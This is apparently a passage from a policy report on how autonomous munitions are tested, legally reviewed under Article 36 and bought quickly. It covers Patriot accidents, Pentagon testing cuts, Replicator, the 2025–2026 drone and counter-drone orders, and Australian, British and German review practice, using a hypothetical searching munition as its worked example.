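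Ding also doubts that more experienced operators could have greatly reduced the risk, since they had so little time and information. But the board found that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, which suggests that experience could have made a large difference if the board's estimate of one minute is right. The Army could also have warned its instructors about the misclassification without changing any code, and the theory of high reliability organizations would predict its failure to do so. Ding accepts that the false missile track in the F/A-18 case fits normal accidents theory best.

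His choice of cases further limits the conclusion. Three accidents and one success cannot show how often waterfall software leads to accidents, because he includes no waterfall system that served for decades without one. The successful system also differed from the others because it was a planning tool and could not fire a weapon. The way the Army bought Patriot's software explains well why known faults survived until 2003, but a full explanation of why three men died must also cover the training, the missing equipment and the airspace plan.

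The practical lesson for buyers is still largely the one Ding drew. Operators should try a munition while engineers can still change its design, and someone has to be responsible for each fault they find, including faults in the training course.

### Fewer testers in the United States

The office best placed to insist on this is shrinking. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the director of operational test and evaluation to cut civilian staff and eliminate any work that duplicated other offices' or that the law did not require. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said one reason was the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield. In November 2025 Hegseth issued a broader order to reduce test oversight and simplify test requirements.

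The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee's defense bill would give it more work on the class of weapon that is hardest to test. Under the bill, Liang reports, the office would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

Outsiders can also see less of the testing. Terrill (2026) reported in August, in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, that the department had ended the public reports. The watchdog group POGO has archived the office's earlier annual reports and its lists of the programs it oversees, which had become much harder to find.

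There are good reasons to think testing takes too long. Major US weapons already take over 12 years on average, and programs often blame delays on problems found in tests. Some oversight may repeat work the services have already done. Longer testing also means that units whose munitions fail under jamming must wait longer for better ones. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money.

GAO agrees that testing happens too late but disagrees about the cause of the delays. It says programs start with unrealistic plans, and tests then reveal existing faults. If the Pentagon skips a test, the fault stays in the weapon until a soldier discovers it. Some evidence suggests that this is already happening. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog finds* (Scanlon, 2026) reported in July that GAO had found weapons reaching users with "undocumented shortfalls"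 in how well they work and survive, because of the staff cuts. The missing documentation matters because a crew can work around a weakness only if someone has told them about it.

In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for speeding up testing without weakening it. It asked the defense secretary and the military departments to rewrite their policies so that testers help shape a program's strategy from the start, test repeatedly as the design develops, use digital twins, and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon accepted seven recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one, but GAO stands by all 13. GAO did not assess whether the November order would help, because it had sent the Pentagon its draft report months before the order. In July 2026 GAO reported that the Pentagon had yet to fully carry out its recommendations on acquisition and testing.

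Early testing and independent oversight serve different purposes, and a faster procurement system needs both. Trials of the hypothetical munition could show in the first month that it confuses ambulances with armored vehicles, while the supplier can still retrain it cheaply. Before the army buys thousands, an independent office could check whether anyone had repeated the trial on a muddy road. But Patriot's history suggests that such an office may not be enough, because the Army had test results that pointed to the danger and still sent crews to war without giving them those results. Testing protects people only if someone with authority over the software, the training or the purchase must respond to the results.

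## Reviewing whether the weapon can be used lawfully

A legal review gives armed forces another chance to turn test results into instructions for crews. The lawyers who decide whether a weapon has any lawful use can also attach conditions that commanders must follow.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty also covers new means of warfare (equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack) and new methods of warfare (general ways of fighting). Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts Israel's Lavender software as a means because it helps people find targets, even though people make the final decision. Buchan counts attacks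 by swarms of AI-enabled drones as a method. On that view, an army that has reviewed a single munition must still review a plan to send 50 of them at once.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Germany and Australia. The United States and Israel have not, but both review new weapons as a matter of policy. Some lawyers argue that Article 36 has become customary law, which binds even states that haven't signed a treaty. The United States rejects this, and Israel praises legal reviews without calling them an obligation.

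The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also derives a duty to review weapons from the Geneva Conventions themselves, whose parties must "ensure respect" for the law of war. Buchan agrees but considers this duty narrower, since a state could meet it by checking a weapon just before fielding it. A party to the protocol must start its review during the study phase.

Fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. This figure comes from a 2019 article, but Buchan still uses it in 2026, and there appears to be no better count. The true number may be higher because, as the campaign group Article 36 (2016) points out, states don't have to publish their reviews and no international body checks them. Even if 40 countries reviewed new weapons, more than three-quarters of the protocol's parties would be neglecting their duty to do so.

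Article 36 leaves the procedure to each state. A standing committee or a single official can conduct the review. The ICRC published a guide in 2006, but states don't have to follow it. In principle, even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser could review a weapon, though Buchan doubts they would have the technical knowledge to review one that uses AI.

The four moments that Article 36 names call for different amounts of work. The table applies Buchan's account of them to the invented munition.

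| Moment | What is happening | What the review involves |
|---|---|---|
| Study | The army pays a university to explore ways of finding a vehicle after the link fails | A light check for designs that could never be lawful |
| Development | The supplier writes the search software | A closer examination, using early test results |
| Acquisition | The army prepares to buy the finished munition | The army's own judgment, even if the supplier or another army has declared the munition lawful |
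| Adoption | The munition is about to enter service | A shorter check, if earlier reviews covered the same version and use |

Legal review at the acquisition stage matters most for an army that buys a finished product. A supplier may exaggerate its munition's accuracy, and another army may have reviewed the munition only for use in a desert. Britain therefore conducts its own review even when a weapon is already in service abroad.

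### Taking the munition through a review

All three versions of the munition need a legal review, including the two that would be exempt from senior review under Directive 3000.09. The version that searches for a new vehicle after losing its link raises the hardest questions.

The review starts with a description of the munition and its intended use. The lawyer needs to know what the warhead contains, how the software chooses a vehicle, and where the army plans to fight. This munition may search within 300 meters of the marked point for up to 30 seconds and attack only listed types of armored vehicle.

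Lawyers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, because almost any weapon would fail if they had to consider every possible misuse. If the army buys the search mode but orders crews never to select it, it could argue that searching is a misuse. That would be hard to believe if the army had asked for the mode in the requirement or trained crews to use it.

The lawyer then works through a series of legal questions.

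| Question | Likely answer for the searching munition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does a treaty ban this type of weapon, as treaties ban chemical weapons? | No, if it has an ordinary explosive warhead | The warhead's contents and the treaties the state has joined |
| Does it cause unnecessary suffering? | Probably not, if armies already use similar warheads | Data on blast, fragments and injuries |
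| Is it indiscriminate, meaning that forces can't direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires? | It depends on the place and the traffic | Recognition errors, position errors and the size of the blast |
| Does any other international law restrict it? | Possibly | Toxic materials, or what the camera records about civilians |

No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that UN talks ended on November 21 with a pledge to develop new rules within two years, but did not settle whether those rules would be legally binding. Buchan argues that if a new treaty bound a state, its lawyers would have to review its existing weapons again. Some states already consider likely changes in the law to avoid paying for a weapon that may soon be illegal.

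The question about suffering can rule out using a particular warhead against a particular target. International law doesn't ban all incendiary weapons, which set things on fire, but Buchan says a reviewer should forbid using an autonomous one against people. It could then attack only structures or empty vehicles. Armored vehicles usually have crews, so an incendiary version of the munition would lose its main purpose.

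Deciding whether the munition is indiscriminate is harder because the legality of an attack depends partly on its circumstances. The commander must direct the attack at a military target, take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and call it off if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders normally make these judgments with the latest information about the target. With the searching munition, the commander has to make them before launch, for every vehicle that might enter the circle during those 30 seconds. The lawyer therefore has to ask whether a commander could know enough to do that.

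### Which test data the lawyer needs

To judge whether the weapon can be used lawfully, the lawyer needs to know what the munition hits by mistake as well as its hit rate, because a strike on an empty field and a strike on an ambulance are very different in law. Suppose testers show the software 950 cars and 50 ambulances, and it mistakes ten of each for armored vehicles. The overall error rate is 2 percent, but the rate for ambulances is 20 percent, a legal problem that a report giving only the overall rate would conceal.

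The lawyer would also want results for:

- position errors near the edge of the circle, with satellite navigation jammed
- people close to the vehicle, including a crew that has climbed out to surrender
- the distance at which the blast and fragments can injure a bystander
- where the armed munition comes down if it finds nothing within 30 seconds

The next step is to combine the error rate with the expected traffic. Suppose the marked vehicle has escaped and only k civilian vehicles remain in the circle. If the munition examines all of them and has a 2 percent chance of mistaking each one for an armored vehicle, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.98ᵏ.

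| Civilian vehicles in the circle | Chance of attacking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | About 10% |
| 20 | About 33% |
| 50 | About 64% |

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but they may not be, since software that mistakes one ambulance for an armored vehicle will probably do the same with an identical ambulance behind it. Still, the calculation shows why a lawyer can't call the munition lawful without specifying where the army will use it.

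The law sets no percentage at which a weapon becomes unlawful. A commander might justify a 2 percent risk to one car in order to stop an armored attack on a town. But a one-in-three risk of hitting a civilian vehicle whenever the target escapes would be very hard to defend, especially if a missile guided by a person could do the same job.

### Approving a weapon with conditions

The lawyer can find the munition unlawful in all circumstances, find it lawful for its intended use, or approve it with conditions. Conditional approval is the most likely outcome for a weapon whose effects depend so much on its surroundings. Under Australia's guide to legal reviews, which Buchan quotes, a reviewer can find a weapon "generally lawful" and add "employment considerations", meaning instructions on its use.

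Buchan gives the example of a driverless vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. Tests show that it tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist for commanders.

A checklist for the munition might read: "Use the search mode only if a drone has watched the area within the last ten minutes and seen no more than two civilian vehicles. Do not use it within one kilometer of a town or hospital. Use only the software version named in this approval." A commander can check each of these conditions. "Avoid areas with civilians" is harder to check, though it sounds stricter, because it doesn't specify how many vehicles are too many or how recent the information has to be.

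A lawyer can also ask for a design change. For example, engineers could load a map of towns into the munition and disable the search mode there. This is harder to ignore than a checklist, although jamming satellite navigation could defeat it.

A legal review's conditions protect people only if the crews who fire the weapon know them. At a 2023 meeting of experts in Sydney, several participants said that users and their legal advisers need to know which conditions the review assumed. Without that information, a commander can't tell whether a planned attack falls within the approval or needs another review.

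### Australia's checks from design to use

Australia has published more than most countries about how legal review fits into procurement. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires staff to seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" when they study, develop, buy or adopt AI for a weapon. The lawyers then decide whether the weapon needs an Article 36 review, and at which stages.

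An older internal rule, which the Australian Department of Defence released after a freedom of information request, is more specific. Staff must involve the department's lawyers at every formal decision point, and a new or materially modified weapon needs a legal review before it enters service. Contractors have the same duty if their contract includes it. If the buyer leaves out that clause, the supplier's engineers may have no duty to tell a lawyer about software changes.

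The 2026 policy also requires an "accountable officer", a named official who is responsible for the system at its current stage. The officer changes as the weapon moves from purchase to service, and the handover must be in writing. Before the handover, the outgoing officer must document the system's risks, limits and controls and pass this information to the new officer. A warning that the munition confuses ambulances with armored vehicles should therefore reach the unit that fires it.

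These rules are based on an idea that Australia presented at the UN talks in 2019 as its "system of control". According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, the system "incrementally builds upon itself", with controls at every stage from design onward. *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) describes Australia's Article 36 legal reviews as a way to keep weapons within acceptable systems of control.

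The table shows how Australian rules and policy could apply to the munition. The right-hand column is illustrative.

| Stage | Australian rule or policy | What it could mean for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Study and design | Seek legal advice as early as possible | Lawyers reject an unlimited search area before anyone writes the software |
| Purchase | Involve lawyers at each decision point | Lawyers ask each bidder for error rates by type of vehicle |
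| Before service | Complete the legal review | The approval limits use near towns |
| Handover | Document and accept risks and limits | The army unit's officer signs for the known problem with ambulances |
| Use | Train users and choose a suitable form of human control | The commander checks the traffic before allowing a search |
| Afterward | Review incidents and effects | Investigators compare each attack with the conditions |

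Spreading the checks this way suits a weapon whose lawfulness depends on its surroundings, because a lawyer can't know how many cars will be on a road next year and a commander in the field can't retrain the software. But each person may assume that somebody else has covered the danger. The lawyer may approve the munition expecting commanders to watch the traffic, while a commander may take the approval as proof that the software can handle it.

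Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) argues that broad principles need a structure for applying them and a measurable legal standard. At the time, Australia had published such a structure, a nine-stage system of control, but no principles for responsible military AI.

The 2026 policy fills part of that gap. Its principles require, for example, that AI perform reliably in well-defined uses and that an identifiable official be accountable for every outcome. It sets no performance figures. It also doesn't require a person to approve each target, since the forms of control it lists range from direct human oversight to machines working with other machines. The accountable officer must therefore record the munition's error rate without knowing how high a rate Australia would accept. The legal review has to decide what rate is acceptable for each weapon and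 each kind of use.

### How Britain, Germany and the United States compare

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews*, serving military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out Britain's reviews on behalf of the ministry's central legal services. The team buying the weapon therefore doesn't make the legal judgment, though under JSP 936 it does assess its own project's ethical risk. A British document from 2016 requires a further review after any change in a system's use or capability.

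Germany also has a national review procedure, one of nine that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2017) described from countries' answers to a questionnaire. Article 36 applied to Germany's purchase of the Helsing and Stark munitions, but the reported conditions attached to the budget committee's vote don't mention a legal review. Members of parliament could ask the ministry to confirm, before the next payment, that lawyers have finished the review.

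The American review is narrower because the Pentagon reviews weapons and weapon systems but not other means and methods of warfare. A targeting sensor inside a missile would normally count as part of the weapon, but separate software that suggests targets to human analysts might not. In Buchan's view, a state bound by Article 36 would have to review that software.

The other difference is in the question lawyers ask. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a reference page from the NATO-linked cyber defense center CCDCOE, quotes a US statement that describes two stages. Lawyers first ask whether the law of war prohibits a new weapon in itself, then review each operation that uses it. The searching munition would probably pass the first stage easily, because an army could use it lawfully against tanks in an empty desert. Most of the legal protection for people on a busy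 road would then come from the second stage. American lawyers may still record limits when they approve the weapon, and they have a strong reason to do so for a munition that chooses its target after the last human decision.

### Why learning systems are hard to review

Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, ask whether the traditional method of review is enough for autonomous weapons. That method works best for weapons that behave much the same way each time. A lawyer can read a report on an artillery shell's blast and predict fairly well what the next shell will do. But for software that has learned to recognize vehicles from pictures, the lawyer has only a success rate from the places where it was tested.

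Even excellent test results can mislead if nobody knows why the software succeeds. Buchan warns that a system may distinguish civilians from combatants in every test and still comply with the law more through "luck than judgement". The hypothetical software that associates mud with armored vehicles could pass its tests by detecting mud, and a lawyer who saw only the results would have no reason to forbid its use on farms.

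Lawyers have never demanded a full explanation of how soldiers recognize a tank, but a commander can question a soldier and expect him or her to notice when something is odd about a new place. The army can learn whether software will notice only by testing it there. If engineers can't explain the test results, the lawyer should give more weight to the variety of the tests and approve the munition only for the conditions the tests covered.

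The enemy can also change how the software behaves. In Buchan's example, someone alters a school bus's appearance so that a system classifies it as a military transport. An approval based on tests with ordinary buses wouldn't cover this, so the lawyer should ask whether testers tried to fool the software.

Buchan says technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may restrict it to defense, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to use under direct human control throughout. If no restriction is both possible and sufficient, the state can't use the weapon. The searching munition is built for attack and nobody can control it once the link fails, so only the restriction to stable and predictable surroundings would leave its search mode usable, and the fighting may happen elsewhere.

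The version that lawyers reviewed may also differ from the one that crews fire. Some systems keep learning during use, and suppliers retrain others to keep up with the enemy. An approval should therefore identify the exact software and forbid learning in the field unless the lawyers have examined it. (When a change requires a new review is a question for the period after fielding.)

### Legal advisers inside defense companies

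Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, partly because software develops quickly. They point out that testing a system for review can take longer than building the next version. A review that starts only when a munition is ready may therefore examine software that the supplier has already replaced.

An adviser who learned in the second month that the search software had been trained without pictures of ambulances could suggest adding some before the main tests. The adviser could also tell engineers which results the army's lawyers, testers and policy officials will ask for.

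Australia has a similar initiative called Lawful by Design. Damian Copeland, who has conducted legal reviews for the Australian Defence Force for more than 15 years, told Australian Defence Magazine that legal questions should come up "before critical design decisions are locked in". According to the magazine, Australia's procurement framework will require companies to show in their bids how they have identified and reduced legal risks. This gives a company that wants the contract a reason to listen to its adviser, whereas companies could ignore the advisers that Wood and Hamilton propose.

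The main objection to having a legal adviser help design a weapon is that the adviser may lose independence. After two years of helping to design a munition, an adviser may see it as a shared achievement and find it hard to tell colleagues that it is unlawful. The pressure would be worse if the company paid the adviser's salary. Army lawyers might also examine the weapon less carefully because a lawyer had been present throughout. That would be a practical mistake and, for a state bound by Article 36, a legal one, because the state can't rely on the manufacturer's opinion.

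Wood and Hamilton can answer that their advisers would have no power to approve anything, so the government's reviewers would remain independent. That is a good answer as long as advising and reviewing stay separate. An army that tried the scheme could bar advisers from reviewing products they had worked on and require the supplier to submit the advisers' written advice with the test results. A company might then consult its adviser less often, since a written warning could later count against its product. The army could reduce that incentive by making a record of early legal advice a condition of the contract, so that a supplier with no warnings to show would have to prove it had asked for advice.

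## Which checks shrink or move when weapons are bought fast

Most schemes for buying weapons faster drop a check, merge it with another, or postpone it until units have the weapon. A postponed test can still find a fault, but by then crews are relying on the weapon. Legal advisers inside a supplier instead save time by finding problems early.

### Five ways to buy quickly

US buyers use several shortened procedures, often more than one in the same purchase. In a commercial solutions opening, the government describes a problem and companies offer products they already sell or are developing. A prototype agreement, officially an "other transaction", is a contract exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. The urgent pathway aims to deliver within two years, and the middle tier within five. In a fly-off, rival suppliers demonstrate their weapons under the same conditions and the buyer chooses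 based on the results.

| Method | Documents | Tests | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial solutions opening | A short problem statement replaces the detailed specification | The company may have done most of the design testing on its own | Officials judge a product whose design is largely finished |
| Prototype agreement | The two sides negotiate terms that ordinary contracts include by default | The prototype trial may double as the test for production | A successful prototype can lead to a production order without a new competition |
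| Urgent pathway | A brief statement of need comes first, and fuller plans wait | Testers concentrate on safety and basic usefulness | Officials can combine decision points |
| Middle tier | Programs need fewer formal plans | Full operational tests may wait until the program changes pathway | There is no Milestone B or C |
| Fly-off | Results partly replace written bids | Design trials, user trials and selection merge into one event | The ranking can become the decision to buy |

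For the hypothetical munition that loses its link, the missing specification would be the most serious gap. If the army asks companies to "hit armored vehicles despite jamming", one may offer the munition that follows the marked vehicle and another may offer the one that searches for a new target, and both would meet the request. The army could restore most of the missing specification with a single page stating the time limit, the search area and the required response to an abort command. Under a prototype agreement, the army also has to negotiate testers' access to data, because the standard clauses don't apply automatically.

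The middle tier pathway depends on technology that already works. GAO found in July 2026 that the Pentagon was using the pathway more, and argued that requiring mature technologies at the start could make rapid delivery possible. A program that starts with an unproven seeker still has to finish developing it, with fewer formal reviews of its progress.

A fly-off is good at comparing products but much weaker at showing that the winner is safe. Suppose 20 suppliers each fly ten attacks, and every munition has a true hit rate of 70 percent. The chance that at least one scores nine or ten hits is about 96 percent, so the army would probably buy a munition that scored at least 90 percent but is no better than the others. Even ten flawless flights would rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent. The buyer can correct for the inflated score by flying the winner again before placing the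 large order and ignoring its contest results.

Directive 3000.09 applies whichever purchasing method the buyer chooses. It still requires compliance with its design rules, realistic tests, legal review and a written record of any exemption from senior review, and it counts a prototype that a unit may fire in combat as fielded. The first senior review is supposed to happen before formal development, but in a fast purchase a company may have finished the design at its own expense before any official sees it. Officials then have to use the review before fielding to address questions about time limits, area limits and bystanders that they would normally have settled earlier.

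The department can change or make exceptions to duties set by its own directive, but officials can't waive those set by an act of Congress.

### Replicator: hundreds instead of thousands

The best-known American attempt to buy autonomous systems quickly is Replicator, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. To keep pace with China, the Pentagon wanted to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous vehicles within 18 to 24 months. They were to be "attritable", which the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains as comparatively cheap, with a greater tolerated risk of losing the system. That tolerance shouldn't extend to mistakes about targets, because a drone that attacks a fishing boat may kill its crew.

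Current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that forces had received hundreds of systems by the deadline. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified. Even if the goal of "multiple thousands" meant only 2,000 and "hundreds" meant 999, the program would have reached only just under half its goal.

Officials gave a more favorable account. Hegseth testified in June 2025 that Replicator had "made enormous strides", though Responsible Statecraft contrasts that claim with the number of drones delivered. Officials told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had put thousands more drones on contract. Supporters also credit Replicator with changing how the Pentagon buys. In an insider history from the Belfer Center, Hicks and her co-writers say the initiative "was never just about buying drones". That may be true, but Hicks founded the program and it missed its main target,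 so she has an obvious reason to emphasize its other purposes.

People familiar with the program told reporters that the military had also struggled to work out how to use some of the systems in the field. Operational testing is supposed to reveal such problems before a large purchase. The public record does not show which tests Replicator shortened, so it would be wrong to blame the shortfall on skipped testing alone. New factories and uncertain funding could also have slowed deliveries.

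Outsiders can't settle the question because the best evidence is secret. In September 2025 the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* examined whether selected systems could meet the needs of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. The whole report is classified, and no redacted version is available. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is an open issue whether even Congress has enough information to oversee the Replicator program.

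It is also unclear how Replicator affected autonomy review. In November 2023 Bajak expected Replicator to speed up hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including on weapons. The Pentagon would not say whether it had begun making those decisions, and it does not appear to have said since. Many Replicator systems may have needed no senior review, because they were unarmed or semi-autonomous.

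The Pentagon responded to the missed deadline by moving the whole portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command, a move it confirmed to The Washington Times (2025). People familiar with the move said officials had worried the program was too slow. The Pentagon then requested about $54 billion for the group for fiscal 2027, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. The request is about 240 times the earlier amount, although the approach's main public results so far were late and its evaluation is secret.

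### The drone orders of 2025

As Replicator neared its deadline, Hegseth gave buying decisions to lower-ranking officers. A July 10, 2025, order on "drone dominance" directed colonels and Navy captains in command to enable the purchase, testing and training needed for small drones, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Directs Widespread Use Of Expendable Drones By End Of 2026*. The order covered aircraft in the two lightest military classes, up to 55 pounds. Each service also had to create a program office for buying drones quickly and new units to spread their use, according to *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices*.

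The order was meant to cut purchasing red tape while increasing the ability to test, according to Everstine's *DOD Memo Calls For Fast UAS Procurement, Increased Testing*. A commander's own trials have advantages, because the crews who will use a drone fly it over the ground where they train. But a brigade doesn't have the resources for 299 flawless flights, and two colonels may find the same fault without telling each other. The commander who wants the drones now also decides whether a disappointing trial matters. If a drone carries a weapon, the military department, not the colonel, is still responsible for its legal review.

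### The risk of moving slowly

Hegseth made the preference for speed a general rule in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. He instructed the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't define alignment, but in AI research the word usually means how well a system's behavior matches what people want from it. For a munition, imperfect alignment could include attacking a vehicle nobody meant to hit.

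The statement is hard to defend or refute in general because the strategy covers such different products. One of its seven lead projects gives AI models to three million employees, and another develops AI agents for battle management, up to the execution of attacks. A mistaken attack can't be undone the way a user can delete a poorly drafted memo. Officials therefore have to weigh the harm from delay against the harm from error separately for each use, and the strategy gives them no method for doing so.

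Hegseth's strategy lists obstacles in test and evaluation, certification and contracting among the "blockers" to eliminate. Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war". The chief digital and AI officer must measure how quickly the lead projects deploy their products, and new commercial models should reach users within 30 days of public release. The strategy sets no comparable measure for errors that tests catch. A second memo issued the same day, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), endorses "continuous test and evaluation", which could help if the tests actually continue and someone acts on the results.

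The under secretary for research and engineering set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that may waive "non-statutory requirements". Directive 3000.09 is non-statutory, so the strategy, read literally, might let the board waive senior review, although the directive reserves that power for the deputy secretary. A program manager who receives such a waiver should also ask for the deputy secretary's signature. Without it, it is unclear whether the waiver is valid and whether Congress would hear of it.

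The board might also be able to waive less prominent rules. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) cites a Pentagon testing manual that requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. That rule also comes from department policy. The board cannot waive the 2026 defense act, which requires an AI security policy and the standard framework for assessing models.

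Courtney's explanation of the delays is more useful than the strategy's list of blockers. Permission to run software on military networks routinely takes three to six months or longer, which makes the 30-day target unrealistic. Much of the work is repeated because each service sets its own standard of evidence and none has to accept or even read another's test results. If the Air Force has tested a model that monitors aircraft engines, the Navy starts again before using it on ship turbines. Courtney proposes a standing certification route with shared standards, whereas the board deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise.

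Sharing test evidence between services is the safest way to save months. A second service can skip the test flights the first has already made and fly only in conditions the first did not cover.

### One manager for speed and for checks

On June 29, 2026, Hegseth gave most of the Pentagon's drone work to one official. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) covers smaller drones, robotic boats and ground vehicles, counter-drone weapons, and the software for autonomy and swarms. It leaves out existing programs in the most expensive class. The manager reports to the deputy secretary. The order tells every part of the department that "speed of execution is paramount".

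The same manager now:

- approves programs at their milestones, as the milestone decision authority
- develops requirements and sets safety certification standards
- decides when a system is ready for mass production
- oversees operational testing
- can halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows

The case for combining these powers is that one person can be held to account. Previously, a safety office could delay a drone without being responsible for the soldiers who went without it, while the program office that delivered the drone didn't have to answer for its accidents. A manager with both duties could stop a bad munition in a day. The order also protects drone staff from hiring freezes and personnel cuts, so the manager could hire good testers even as the Pentagon's independent testing office shrinks.

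Delays are easier to see than flaws in the weapon. The manager must send the deputy secretary a monthly progress update and report every quarter on production milestones and test outcomes. A late delivery will appear in those reports immediately, but a weakness in target recognition will appear only if testers looked for it, and the manager decides how thoroughly they look. Halting a weapon would also mean admitting that an earlier approval was wrong.

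Senior review remains a separate check because the order doesn't change Directive 3000.09, but some of the reviewers also help oversee the drone portfolio. The portfolio's manager takes direction from an executive board chaired by the deputy secretary, who can waive the senior reviews. The board includes the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for acquisition and for research, who each have a vote at one or both reviews. The order does not name the under secretary for policy as a member, so that official may be the only approver without a direct part in running the portfolio. The manager must still coordinate with the under secretary for policy on any revision of autonomy policy.

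The order gives lawyers some protection that testers don't get. The Pentagon's general counsel must approve the manager's legal advisers and supervises them, so the manager can't simply replace a lawyer who finds a weapon unlawful. The order doesn't mention the director of operational test and evaluation, but the director's duties under federal law continue for the programs that office oversees.

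The manager can also classify details of the portfolio, leads its dealings with Congress, and must be consulted before other parts of the department discuss such programs with lawmakers. A congressional committee that wants an independent opinion on a failed trial may therefore have to go through the office responsible for the weapon.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

As a next step, Hegseth wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units and have operators and entrepreneurs adapt weapons together. On September 30, 2026, he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, with "service-like authorities" and a plan to "fuse procurement with operations" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A year-long effort called Project Agincourt is preparing the command.

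The Pentagon doesn't yet have the legal powers it wants for the command. A November 30 memo tells officials to confer with Congress about those powers by December 31 and to nominate a four-star commander by January 7, 2027. According to Vincent, the memo notes that the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't legislate. Congress could therefore lose its best opportunity to attach conditions by failing to act.

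A command that both buys and fights will learn quickly when its munitions miss. But it will also decide what to buy, press for delivery and use the weapons. When a service, a program office and a combat command hold those roles separately, they can check one another. Neither the announcement nor the milestones in the memo explain how the command would share authority with the portfolio manager, so someone preparing a test plan would have to ask which of them can reject it.

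### Counter-drone weapons: ten days for the lawyers

Counter-drone weapons are the most detailed example of how the Pentagon shortens approvals. Many qualify for the defensive exemptions from senior review, so the Pentagon relies more on safety and legal reviews. Inside the United States, those reviews must also cover risks to airliners and people living near military bases.

Hegseth's directive, dated September 28, 2026, and released on October 2, instructs reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) reproduces the department's release, which describes the changes.

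| Approval | What changes | Remaining safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Running software on military networks | One process for the whole department, taking days or weeks instead of months | Only for tested and validated systems |
| Using radio frequencies | Officials review the process and recommend ways to speed it up | Users still need the approval |
| Weapons safety | No second review of the same system, configuration and use | A new review if a material change creates a new risk |
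| Legal review | Generally finished within ten days, then shared | The ten days start when lawyers have the necessary information |
| Any approval | After 30 days without action, the requester notifies the secretary's office | The authority can still refuse |

Several of these changes are sensible. A second safety review of an identical weapon for the same use rarely reveals much, though "the same use" should mean similar surroundings as well as the same type of target. An interceptor that is safe over an empty range in New Mexico may drop debris on houses beside another base. Ten days may also be enough for a legal review if the lawyer has good test data. This safeguard depends on when the ten days start, so the lawyer should list the necessary information at the outset.

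The incentives favor approval, however. An official who denies a request must document the reason and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the military's defenses against drones. The release mentions no similar duty for an official who approves one. Reviewers may reasonably conclude that a doubtful approval will cause them less trouble than a doubtful refusal. Requiring a short rationale for both would remove that bias with little extra work.

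The task force is under the portfolio manager. Its director may approve individual counter-drone efforts of up to $50 million, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Army to lead Joint Interagency Task Force 401*. At a hypothetical price of $5,000 each, $50 million would buy 10,000 interceptors.

A corrected copy of the directive, dated November 5, removed a deputy general counsel from the procedure, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The first version had relied on this lawyer, who was responsible for the new portfolio managers' programs. The corrected copy sends completed legal reviews to the general counsel's office through the task force's own legal adviser. It also deletes a sentence providing that "a fielding review will be coordinated" with the deputy general counsel's assistance.

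The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change, which removed the directive's sentence promising a fielding review. A footnote describes the change as removing references to the deputy general counsel, so the sentence may have been removed only because it named that official. Other rules may still require a fielding review, and the department said in its release that the directive doesn't authorize anyone to break the law or compromise safety. Before relying on the shorter text, a buyer should identify which rule governs the fielding review for a particular weapon.

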